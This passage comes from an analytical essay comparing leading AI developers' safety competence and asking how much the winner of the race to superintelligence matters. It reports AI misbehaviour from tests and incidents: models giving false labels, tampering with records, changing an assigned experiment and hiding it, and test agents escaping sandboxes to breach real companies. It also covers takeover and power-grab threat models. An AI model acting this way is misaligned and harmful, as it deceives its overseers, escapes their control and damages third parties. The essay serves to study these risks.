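All of the gap comes from the middle row. It equals the probability that success at alignment depends on skill, multiplied by A's advantage in that case: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Moving 10 points of probability from the middle row to the hopeless one lowers survival to 81% under A and 65% under B, which shrinks the gap to 16 points.

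People do disagree by about that much. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a 2025 post, describes a conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic. He and the post's author agreed that a lot depended on whether there was a 15% chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5%. The author said that at 5% they would be unsure how to weigh this danger against catastrophic misuse. They suspected Anthropic's employees of having biased reasons for low estimates, but admitted that proving them wrong had been harder than expected.

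Extreme views have different effects under the two standards of success. Suppose there is a 95% chance that alignment is hopeless, a 5% chance that it is achievable with skill, and no chance that it is easy. Survival is then 4.5% likely under A and 2.5% likely under B. That 2-point gap is very small for anyone who could choose to have neither developer build the AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to persuade people to stop. But for someone who can only choose between A and B, it matters that A is 1.8 times as likely to keep humanity alive, up from 1.29 times in the table. The value-laden standard depends on this ratio, so under it A would now be the better winner even if B's future were 1.67 times as good as A's.

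Now suppose that alignment is 95% likely to be easy, with the remaining 5% in the middle row. Survival is 99.5% under A and 97.5% under B. The gap is again 2 points, but A is only 1.02 times as likely to keep humanity alive, and almost any difference in values would outweigh that. So "it doesn't matter who builds it" describes competence better in the optimist's world than in the pessimist's, unless the pessimist thinks the chance of success is exactly zero. *If Anyone Builds It* gives success "almost no chance", which is still more than zero.

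### Enough time to use the skill

A developer with excellent alignment researchers also needs to give them time to work. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes how careful companies might get that time if governments fail to agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would together stop advancing their AI and "burn the lead" they hold over the nearest company that does not, using that time for alignment research. They would release superintelligence just before that company could overtake them. They would wait until the last moment to pause because their own AI would by then be close to superintelligence and could help with the research.

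Alexander calls this plan dangerous but can't think of a better one if the race continues. It requires a long lead, companies that will actually use that lead for safety when the time comes, and alignment teams good enough to make progress in the time available. The lead should be measured against the nearest careless rival. If A is three weeks ahead of an equally careful company, which is two months ahead of everyone else, the two may have nearly three months if they trust each other enough to pause.

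In the November LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) attributes a one-company version of this plan to Anthropic, inferring it from the company's behaviour rather than from anything it has announced. On this account, Anthropic races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and uses up its lead on alignment research. After that it completes the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI, and gambles on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would end the danger, for example by stopping everyone else from building unsafe AI.

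CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed but offers six arguments in its favour:

- Lasting safety from existential catastrophe is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few complete plans for achieving it.
- If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best available.
- People today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gaining power.
- Anthropic's models are less "prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning that they misbehave less in ordinary, visible ways.
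- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Of these arguments, only the comparison with OpenAI's models is directly about Anthropic being more competent at safety, and good behaviour in current models is limited evidence of how well a company would align superintelligence. The argument from human immorality is about values. The argument from negligible risk removes the competence reason, because Anthropic's skill at preventing misalignment would not matter if misalignment were not a danger. If Anthropic has improved its competitors' practices, humanity depends less on Anthropic winning.

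CA23 first objects that Anthropic probably won't have much of a lead to give up, perhaps less than a month. Anthropic may have had a longer lead earlier in the year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, quotes Amodei as saying that holding back its Mythos model from February to June probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The two estimates are compatible, since holding back a model shortens the lead. Both are rough, and Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large.

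The problem might need ten years of research, and a developer would have to work 120 times as fast to do that in a month. Advanced AI might provide some of that speed, which is why Alexander wants to do the research at the last moment. But the AI would have to be good at alignment research in particular. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Later models may not share this weakness, but as long as they do, AI will help companies race more than it helps them use a lead safely.

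So the difficulty of alignment depends on the time available. A problem that A's researchers could solve in two years is hopeless if they get three weeks. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi lists the same point among the cruxes of the dispute over whether companies should stop. As he reads Alexander, stopping unilaterally makes sense only on certain assumptions, including that alignment is "highly doomed", either in general or if the race continues.

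### The will to use it

A developer may not spend all of its lead on safety. Suppose A makes two units of progress on alignment a month and B makes one, and whichever wins will be three months ahead. If A would spend only one month on alignment before launching and B would spend all three, A would make two units of progress and B would make three. B would be the safer winner, despite being less skilled, because it is willing to spend more time on safety.

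This is how a developer's values can affect survival before it has any power to use well or badly. Enmity, the e in Armstrong and colleagues' model, can show how it works. Suppose a developer that rushes has a 90% chance of winning, and a 70% chance that its AI is safe if it does. If it delays to do more safety work, its chance of winning falls to 60%, but the chance that its AI is safe rises to 90%. Its rival's AI would be safe 70% of the time in either case. Since the rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e to the developer, its expected payoffs are:

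- rushing: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 × (1 − e) = 0.63 + 0.07 × (1 − e)
- delaying: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × (1 − e) = 0.54 + 0.28 × (1 − e)

Delaying is better for the developer when 0.21 × (1 − e) is greater than 0.09, that is, when e is below about 0.57. A developer will therefore delay if it values its rival's safe victory at least 43% as much as its own. A developer that values it less will rush, even if its researchers are just as good. Humanity's chance of survival is 82% if the developer delays and 70% if it rushes.

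A sincere belief that rivals would abuse the power raises e just as a wish for profit does, so a developer's confidence in its own good values can make it less willing to delay. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote in The New York Times that Amodei seems to believe both that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on Anthropic building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors. Someone who believes both has reason to be careful and to hurry. In an essay, Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But he also writes there that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

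A developer can be willing to make sacrifices for safety without intending to use its power well. A would-be dictator would have nothing to rule if his AI took over, so he may well pay for extra tests. If survival is the only standard, he counts as a good winner as long as he is careful. So a company's sacrifices for safety are only weak evidence that it would share its power.

Willingness also changes with circumstances. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if it could not keep its models safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning has some merit, since one company's pause may not make the world safer if the others carry on. But a developer's will to pause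 may then be weakest in a close race, when it also has the least time. Even if we expect A to be careful after winning, it may be less careful with a rival two weeks behind it.

Companies also have trouble acting on this kind of judgement. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* predicts a period in which staff suspect that a training run could be dangerous but continue because a totalitarian rival is still training its own model. It also notes that moving capability researchers onto safe work is awkward. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) offers a partial answer. He proposes that a single company publicly stop its capability research, on terms that fit its own teams, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume if the pause did not lead others to pause. But he warns that promising a conditional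 pause isn't necessarily easier than pausing unconditionally, because the company must then act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals will do. A company deciding when to stop using up its lead would face the same difficulty.

### What rivals can copy

Humanity may benefit from a skilled and willing developer's safety work even if that developer doesn't win. Amodei's account of Anthropic's purpose relies on this. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and Anthropic said in an early explanation of its strategy that it had focused on releasing "a steady stream of safety-oriented research". Practices can also spread through recruitment. When new hires chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this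 a few times. He has good reason to remember the successes, and thezvi suspects that some candidates may cite a practice to show that they fit in. But if the effect is real, it doesn't require Anthropic to be ahead, though Amodei says it is weaker when the company isn't leading.

Common standards can spread safety skill further. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi relays Anthropic's own assessment that its policy on when to release new models led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. California and New York then wrote the idea into law. Joint evaluation could also spread skill. Amodei wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's. An evaluator who had worked inside several companies could tell the weakest one which of its tests had gaps, as far as confidentiality rules allowed.

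Suppose sharing of this kind raises humanity's chance of survival under B from 70% to 85%, while the chance under A stays at 90%. A's advantage falls from 20 percentage points to 5. If each developer has a 50% chance of winning, the overall chance of survival rises from 80% to 87.5%. To get the same improvement without sharing, A's chance of winning would have to rise from 50% to 87.5%, which would be very hard to achieve in a close race. In this case, spreading safety competence is a more promising way to improve the chance of survival than helping A win.

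Under the value-laden standard, sharing makes A's skill matter even less. A is now only 1.06 times as likely as B to keep humanity alive, so B would be the better winner if its future were 6% better than A's. With the values from the earlier example, 0.3 for A's future and 0.5 for B's, B's victory would be worth 0.425 and A's would still be worth 0.27.

If sharing safety research also helps competitors build better AI, Bostrom's warning about openness applies, because A would lose some of the lead it needs for caution. In the example, however, sharing would still do more good than harm unless survival under A fell below 75%. The chance that B ignores the advice may be the more serious problem. If B has only a one in three chance of adopting A's methods, survival under B rises to 75% on average instead of 85%, and A keeps 15 points of its advantage.

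Some kinds of competence are also hard to put in a paper. A researcher can publish a test for hidden goals, but the judgement to notice when a reassuring result looks wrong comes from experience. Other companies can hire people with this judgement, as Anthropic's founders showed when they left OpenAI, but this takes time. Culture is even harder to copy, and thezvi thinks that even Anthropic's safety culture, though relatively strong, is inadequate.

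A developer also cannot make a rival willing to use what it has learned, but a government can partly make up for a rival's unwillingness. Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the speed of development. These laws would force an unwilling developer to run certain tests, but it would be much harder to make that developer look for dangers the drafters had not thought of.

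## How far do the leading developers differ in safety competence?

The 20-point gap in survival between A and B came entirely from the cases where skill decided the outcome. Nobody can measure an advantage like that directly, because no company has yet had to align an AI that could take over the world. Outsiders can instead compare the companies' safety research, their day-to-day care, and what their models do when they get a chance to misbehave. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by publishing excellent work on deceptive AI but leaving a test machine connected to the internet by mistake.

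### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents and partly from a survey that five of the companies answered, and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, using fixed standards but weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

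| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

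The other four companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) scored below 0.9. Google DeepMind scored 0.69 points higher than Meta, a gap slightly larger than the spread among the top three.

Anthropic's clearest leads over OpenAI are in governance, current harms and information sharing. These matter, but they are less closely related to the skill of aligning a powerful AI than existential safety is. That domain covers a company's strategy for controlling AI at or above human level, its monitoring of models used inside the company, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in it, though they could still differ slightly, since each letter grade covers a range of three or four tenths of a point. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three companies, which did better than the rest only because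 they had done more research and given more help to outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risks "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The reviewers also found the same weaknesses in daily practice at nearly every company. None had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm, and almost none had an independent expert check its safety evaluations. OpenAI said that outside testers finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use", by which time a dangerous model could have done damage inside the company. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the broadest range of risks, and another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research without human help.

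Some of the indicators have little to do with competence. The experts considered each company's military work, its protections for whistleblowers, and whether it had endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could therefore improve its grade by changing its policies without learning anything new about alignment. The Future of Life Institute also admits that it is hard to tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure, so the index favours companies that publish a lot, as Anthropic does. The institute could not assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, and its method may undervalue safety culture. If culture is the skill that rivals find hardest to copy, the index may miss some of a developer's lasting advantage.

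### An outside check on Anthropic's reasoning

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the report with access to some non-public material and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

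Much of the evidence came from an internal survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field, indicated that it could not do this.

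So Anthropic was right about the risk, but its report did not establish the reasons. That kind of mistake is tolerable while models are well short of the danger, but near the threshold it could leave a company badly wrong. The review is less useful for comparing companies, because it doesn't show how well OpenAI's or Google's internal arguments would withstand the same inspection. Anthropic deserves some credit for submitting to the review. METR expected the company to revise the public version in response, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different danger, found the evidence "generally clearly represented".

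Anthropic has not made outside review automatic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the next risk report, in August, but had not done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that if he were on the trust, he would at least request one next time.

### The same tests for everyone's models

Researchers can compare companies more directly by giving their models the same tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios. In each one, an AI system plays a user who pressures the model to lie, manipulate someone, resist correction or do something harmful. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims to have start-up experience and pushes the model to withdraw its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5,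 and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

Anthropic's two best models passed about 90% of the scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 87.1%. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 70.9%, xAI's Grok 4.1 passed 66.7%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 57.4%. This is roughly the order in the AI Safety Index, with a small gap between Anthropic and OpenAI and much larger gaps below them.

The judge is a Claude model, so it might favor Anthropic's models. The researchers checked its scores against those of 50 people and found a strong correlation (0.84). The project's *Alignment Leaderboard* also compares three judges on about 450 conversations. The Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, and judges from OpenAI and Google scored them 0.39 points higher, so the judge's origin doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. However, the Claude judge and the people often disagreed about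 which specific failures had occurred, which suggests that the overall scores are more reliable than the explanations for them.

The ranking changes from test to test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave AI agents (models that act through software tools) opportunities to misbehave in simulated workplaces. In one test, an agent objected to an experiment an AI company had told it to run. In another, the founder of a failing start-up asked an agent to help hide a suspicious payment to himself. The researchers ran these tests 20 times per model. In the last test, a model had to label other models' transcripts, and was told that an honest label would train future models to stop refusing something it might think they were right to refuse. This table shows how often some of the models did the wrong thing.

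| Model | Changed the experiment without permission | Tampered with company records | Gave a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.1% |

Claude models were the least likely to help with the fraud and by far the most likely to give false labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best record on labels and the worst on the experiment, where it hid its interference in 11 of its 19 cases. Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the only other model that hid anything in the experiment, and it did so once.

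The researchers warn against using these rates to rank the models. Twenty runs is a small sample, and they searched for scenarios that would make particular models fail. They also built the labelling test around refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to defend, so another test might have found a similar weakness in GPT-5.5. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic and a third did the work on an Anthropic fellowship, though a company trying to flatter its own models would probably not have published the last column.

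Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In an earlier comparison, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly better behaved than GPT-5, but noted that the result was harder to interpret because Sonnet often speculated about whether it was being tested.

### One company's models against each other

In Petrova and Burden's results, Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's best differ by 2.9 points. OpenAI's older GPT-4o passed 64.0%, 23.1 points below GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was 10.1 points below its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Switching from either older model to the same company's newer one would have gained a customer far more than switching between the two companies' newest models.

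Lynch and colleagues found a similar spread but no steady improvement. Opus 4.6 interfered with the experiment in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.7 in 2, and Opus 4.8 in 5. Even with so few runs, the difference between 13 and 2 is too large to be chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 interfered in 5 and 7 runs, so whether Anthropic looked better or worse than OpenAI depended on which Claude model was tested.

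The results were just as mixed when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, after both companies had relaxed some of their external safety filters. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Opus 4 in most respects, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than comparable Claude models, especially in helping users do harm.

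Two results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, raise the same difficulty. In August 2026, AISI attributed 17 of 19 unauthorized actions by models to an Anthropic model and the other 2 to an OpenAI model. In September, it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

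The August result makes Anthropic look much worse than OpenAI. If the two models had equal opportunities and each action was independent of the others, a split as uneven as 17 to 2 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. For example, the actions may not be independent, because one run that goes badly wrong can produce several unsanctioned actions. The September result shows OpenAI's newer model misbehaving 4.6 times as often as its older one. Some of that increase may come from ability rather than inclination, because an agent has to be good at hacking to complete an attack. That is little reassurance, because the developer that wins a race to advanced AI will have an even more capable model.

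These results are evidence against treating any company's record as a stable trait. A developer wins with one model, probably one nobody has tested yet, and that model could behave less like the company's current models than those models behave like a rival's.

### When test agents reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, companies discovered that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations. These incidents are better evidence of safety competence than simulations in one respect, because real people had to notice them and respond.

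The largest incident was OpenAI's. According to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), an agent powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model began trying to leave its test environment around July 9. It broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, from July 11 to 13, and also compromised a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI detected the attack only after it had been contained. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI was responsible for both the agents and the test environment.

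Anthropic then audited its own tests and found that its models had breached three organisations, the earliest in April. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the models had run 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations, all supposedly cut off from the internet. In one breach, a model stole credentials and a database containing production data. In another, a model distributed malicious software and stole credentials. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Two of the three victims had not noticed the breaches until Anthropic told them. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

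Anthropic found three breaches in 141,006 evaluations, but few of those evaluations may have given a model the chance to attack a real target. The relevant figure is how often a model did so when it had the chance. A former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told the reporters that many people in the field would see the lapse as "sloppy". Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, pointed out that Anthropic found the breaches because it started looking for them. On that reasoning, a company with no known incidents may have looked less hard.

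Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. Reuters reported that Irregular, the firm running the test, had given the model internet access through a configuration error. Google was the last of the four companies to disclose a breach, in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had notified all four in late July.

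The AI Safety Index could not account for any of this, because its evidence ended on June 3. By then, an Anthropic model had already broken into a real company, and neither Anthropic nor the experts giving it the highest grades knew. Good published frameworks did not prevent the breach, and it went unnoticed for about three months. Even so, Anthropic audited its tests within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and published what it found, which a company that cared only about its reputation might not have done.

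### One contractor, several failures

Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular called the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and later extended the claim to Google. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which had left machines open to the internet while the models were told they had no access. Irregular said there were "no current open issues", but would not tell Martin whether other clients had been affected, or whether "issues" meant faulty configurations or undisclosed breaches.

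The attack on Hugging Face less clearly belongs with the others. Irregular described Meta's case as a problem with the evaluation environment rather than an escape from it, whereas OpenAI's agent did escape. OpenAI had also traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents by July 20, before Irregular's warnings. Irregular may therefore have meant a different OpenAI breach, in which case OpenAI had two different failures that summer.

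If one contractor's mistake exposed several companies, the breaches at Anthropic and Meta are weak evidence of which company is more competent. They do show that both trusted an outside firm's assurance that the machines were isolated and did not check it well enough. Companies also share contractors, training methods and ideas about monitoring models, and a weakness in any of these could affect whoever wins.

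Dangers that every developer faces affect the two standards of success differently. Suppose one such danger has a 20% chance of causing a takeover, on top of the risks that depend on each developer's skill. The chance of survival falls from 90% to 72% under A and from 70% to 56% under B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, so somebody who cares only about survival has less reason to prefer A. But A is still 1.29 times as likely to keep humanity alive, so the comparison under the value-laden standard doesn't change. If the shared danger instead accounts for some of the risk that people had blamed on B's incompetence, A's proportional advantage shrinks too.

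When several developers share a failure, one company's disclosure can also help the others find it. Anthropic discovered its breaches because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and other companies can now check their test environments for the same fault.

### What companies gave up

Safety skill protects humanity only if a company is willing to take the time to use it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused its other training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI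 pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume this work only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's testing was good enough to catch the problem and its managers were willing to act on it, but its training had produced a model with this flaw.

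Anthropic's sacrifices that summer were smaller. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also held back its Mythos model earlier in the year. How much each company paused is a poor measure of its competence, because OpenAI had the most serious incidents and so had the most to fix, and a more competent company might have had no reason to stop. The pauses show that both companies will make some sacrifices after a visible failure. Neither has yet faced the harder case, in which a company suspects a danger that it can't demonstrate and a rival is about to overtake it.

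Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous, took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under this version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Kaplan was defending the new version when he said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense.

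The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed. Outsiders can criticise these, but criticism does not stop a training run. One of the index's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Willingness may therefore be correlated, as the breaches were. If each company's caution depends on its rivals' caution, one company abandoning its safeguards could lead the others to loosen theirs.

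Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans and criticising both Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up money by resigning, and his sincerity is hard to doubt. One resignation is limited evidence about a company of thousands. Because he criticised both companies, his resignation is a better reason to lower the estimated chance that humanity survives if either one wins than to widen the estimated gap between them.

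### How big a gap in survival?

The earlier table assumed a 50% probability that alignment was a problem that skill could solve. In those cases, A succeeded 90% of the time and B 50%, a difference of 40 points. Nothing known about Anthropic and OpenAI supports a difference that large. Experts gave them the same grade on existential safety, their best models were 3 points apart on the widest behavioural test, and agents from both broke into real organisations without their developers noticing.

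There is still some reason to think Anthropic is ahead. It has the best overall grades, its models usually did better in Petrova and Burden's tests, and OpenAI's containment failures were more serious. A gap of 5 to 10 points between Anthropic and OpenAI seems defensible in the cases where skill matters. For Google DeepMind, whose grades were somewhat lower and whose Gemini models did markedly worse on some tests, the gap might be 10 to 15 points. For Meta and xAI, which both failed on existential safety, 20 to 30 points is plausible. The reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

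Putting these judgements into the earlier table shows what they would mean. Anthropic takes the place of A, with the same illustrative 90% chance of survival.

| If this company wins instead | Its success where skill matters | Chance of survival | Anthropic's advantage | How many times as likely under Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80–85% | 85–87.5% | 2.5–5 points | 1.03–1.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 75–80% | 82.5–85% | 5–7.5 points | 1.06–1.09 |
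| Meta or xAI | 60–70% | 75–80% | 10–15 points | 1.13–1.20 |

The first row could be wrong even about who is ahead, since AISI's August result and Anthropic's performance on false labels both point the other way. The difference between two companies' next models could also easily exceed 10 points in either direction, for reasons unrelated to lasting skill. The last row is better supported, because the index and the behavioural tests agree on it, and a company without a serious safety team will struggle to use even the methods that others publish.

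The true gaps could be larger or smaller than these, because today's tests mostly measure how models behave when humans can still understand and correct them. A modest research advantage might grow if each generation of AI helps to align the next, but that is a guess about future AI.

Pessimists about alignment should not expect the choice between the two leaders to matter much more. If there is again a 95% chance that alignment is hopeless and a 5% chance that skill can achieve it, survival would be 4.5% likely under Anthropic and 4% to 4.25% likely under OpenAI, a ratio of 1.06 to 1.13. The earlier ratio of 1.8 assumed the 40-point difference. Against Meta or xAI, the ratio would be 1.29 to 1.5, large enough to outweigh a moderate difference in values.

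## How much do the winner's values change the long-run future?

On the estimates above, humanity is 1.03 to 1.06 times as likely to survive if Anthropic wins as if OpenAI wins. By the ratio rule, someone using the value-laden standard should prefer OpenAI if the future would be 7% better under OpenAI, assuming humanity survives. The futures that two companies' leaders aim for can easily differ in value by more than that, but much of the difference may disappear before it affects the long-run future.

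### From aims to outcomes

A winner's aims shape the long-run future only if:

- its AI does what the developer intends
- the developer keeps control of that AI against its government and investors
- its lead turns into power that lasts
- its aims survive having that power

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, doubts that developers will manage even the first of these. According to the introduction to his Hinton Lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and easily as they can. Like other dangers that every developer faces, this risk lowers the chance of survival but barely changes how the possible winners compare under the value-laden standard.

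A developer that aligns its AI might still lose control of it to someone else. In *The importance of AI character* (2026), MacAskill and Davidson warn that if an AI seems to encode the values of a single company, the government may reasonably see that company as a threat to national security and nationalise it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for the dangers of concentrated power. Investors also have influence, as OpenAI's restructuring showed. If the US government took over whichever American company was ahead, who held the power would depend much less on whether that company was Anthropic or OpenAI.

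A lead must also become power that rivals can't take back. Stefan Torges warns in the Forethought article *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) that unconstrained control over powerful enough AI could give one person or a small group a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as a position that lets its holder achieve "complete world domination". Nobody is close to that today. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns even 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

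Hadshar's summary of her argument, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, lists several ways AI could change this. Automation could reduce the value of human labour and give small groups huge AI workforces, and an intelligence explosion could put one developer far ahead of the others. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball, who runs a team at OpenAI but was giving his own views, explains why the value of labour matters so much. He points out that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and people willing to pay the taxes that fund them. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software could replace the officials, and data centres could produce the revenue, which would leave a ruler little reason to bargain with anyone else.

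Ball's argument better explains how a government could make its power permanent than how a company, which starts without an army, could seize power. A company might do so through secret loyalties. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns of AI systems that seem to serve society but are loyal to one person or a small group. A developer that sold such systems to governments and armies might not need to defeat them.

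Finally, the winner has to keep the values it had before it won. Nobody has ever held this much power, so the evidence is indirect, but it isn't encouraging. Competition alone was enough to make Anthropic drop its pledge to pause and OpenAI's leaders stop mentioning their promise to stop and assist. After a decisive victory, there might be no rival, court or regulator able to hold the winner to its word. Its founders would also eventually die or retire, and their successors might want something else. The founders could prevent this by having AI enforce their aims forever, but then nobody could correct their mistakes.

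Together, these conditions can greatly reduce the effect of the winner's values. Suppose that humanity survives, and that the developer has a 50% chance of keeping control of its AI, a 20% chance of then turning its lead into lasting power, and a 50% chance of keeping its aims. Its aims then have a 5% chance of deciding the long-run future. Suppose also that the future is otherwise worth 0.1 whoever wins, which is close to MacAskill's estimate. If A's aims would also produce a future worth 0.1, and B's would produce one worth 0.2, then V_A is 0.1 and V_B is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.105.

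More generally, if B's aims would make the future k times as good as A's, and they prevail with probability q, then:

V_B / V_A = 1 + q × (k − 1)

| Chance that the winner's aims prevail (q) | B's aims are 2 times as good | 5 times as good | 10 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.45 |
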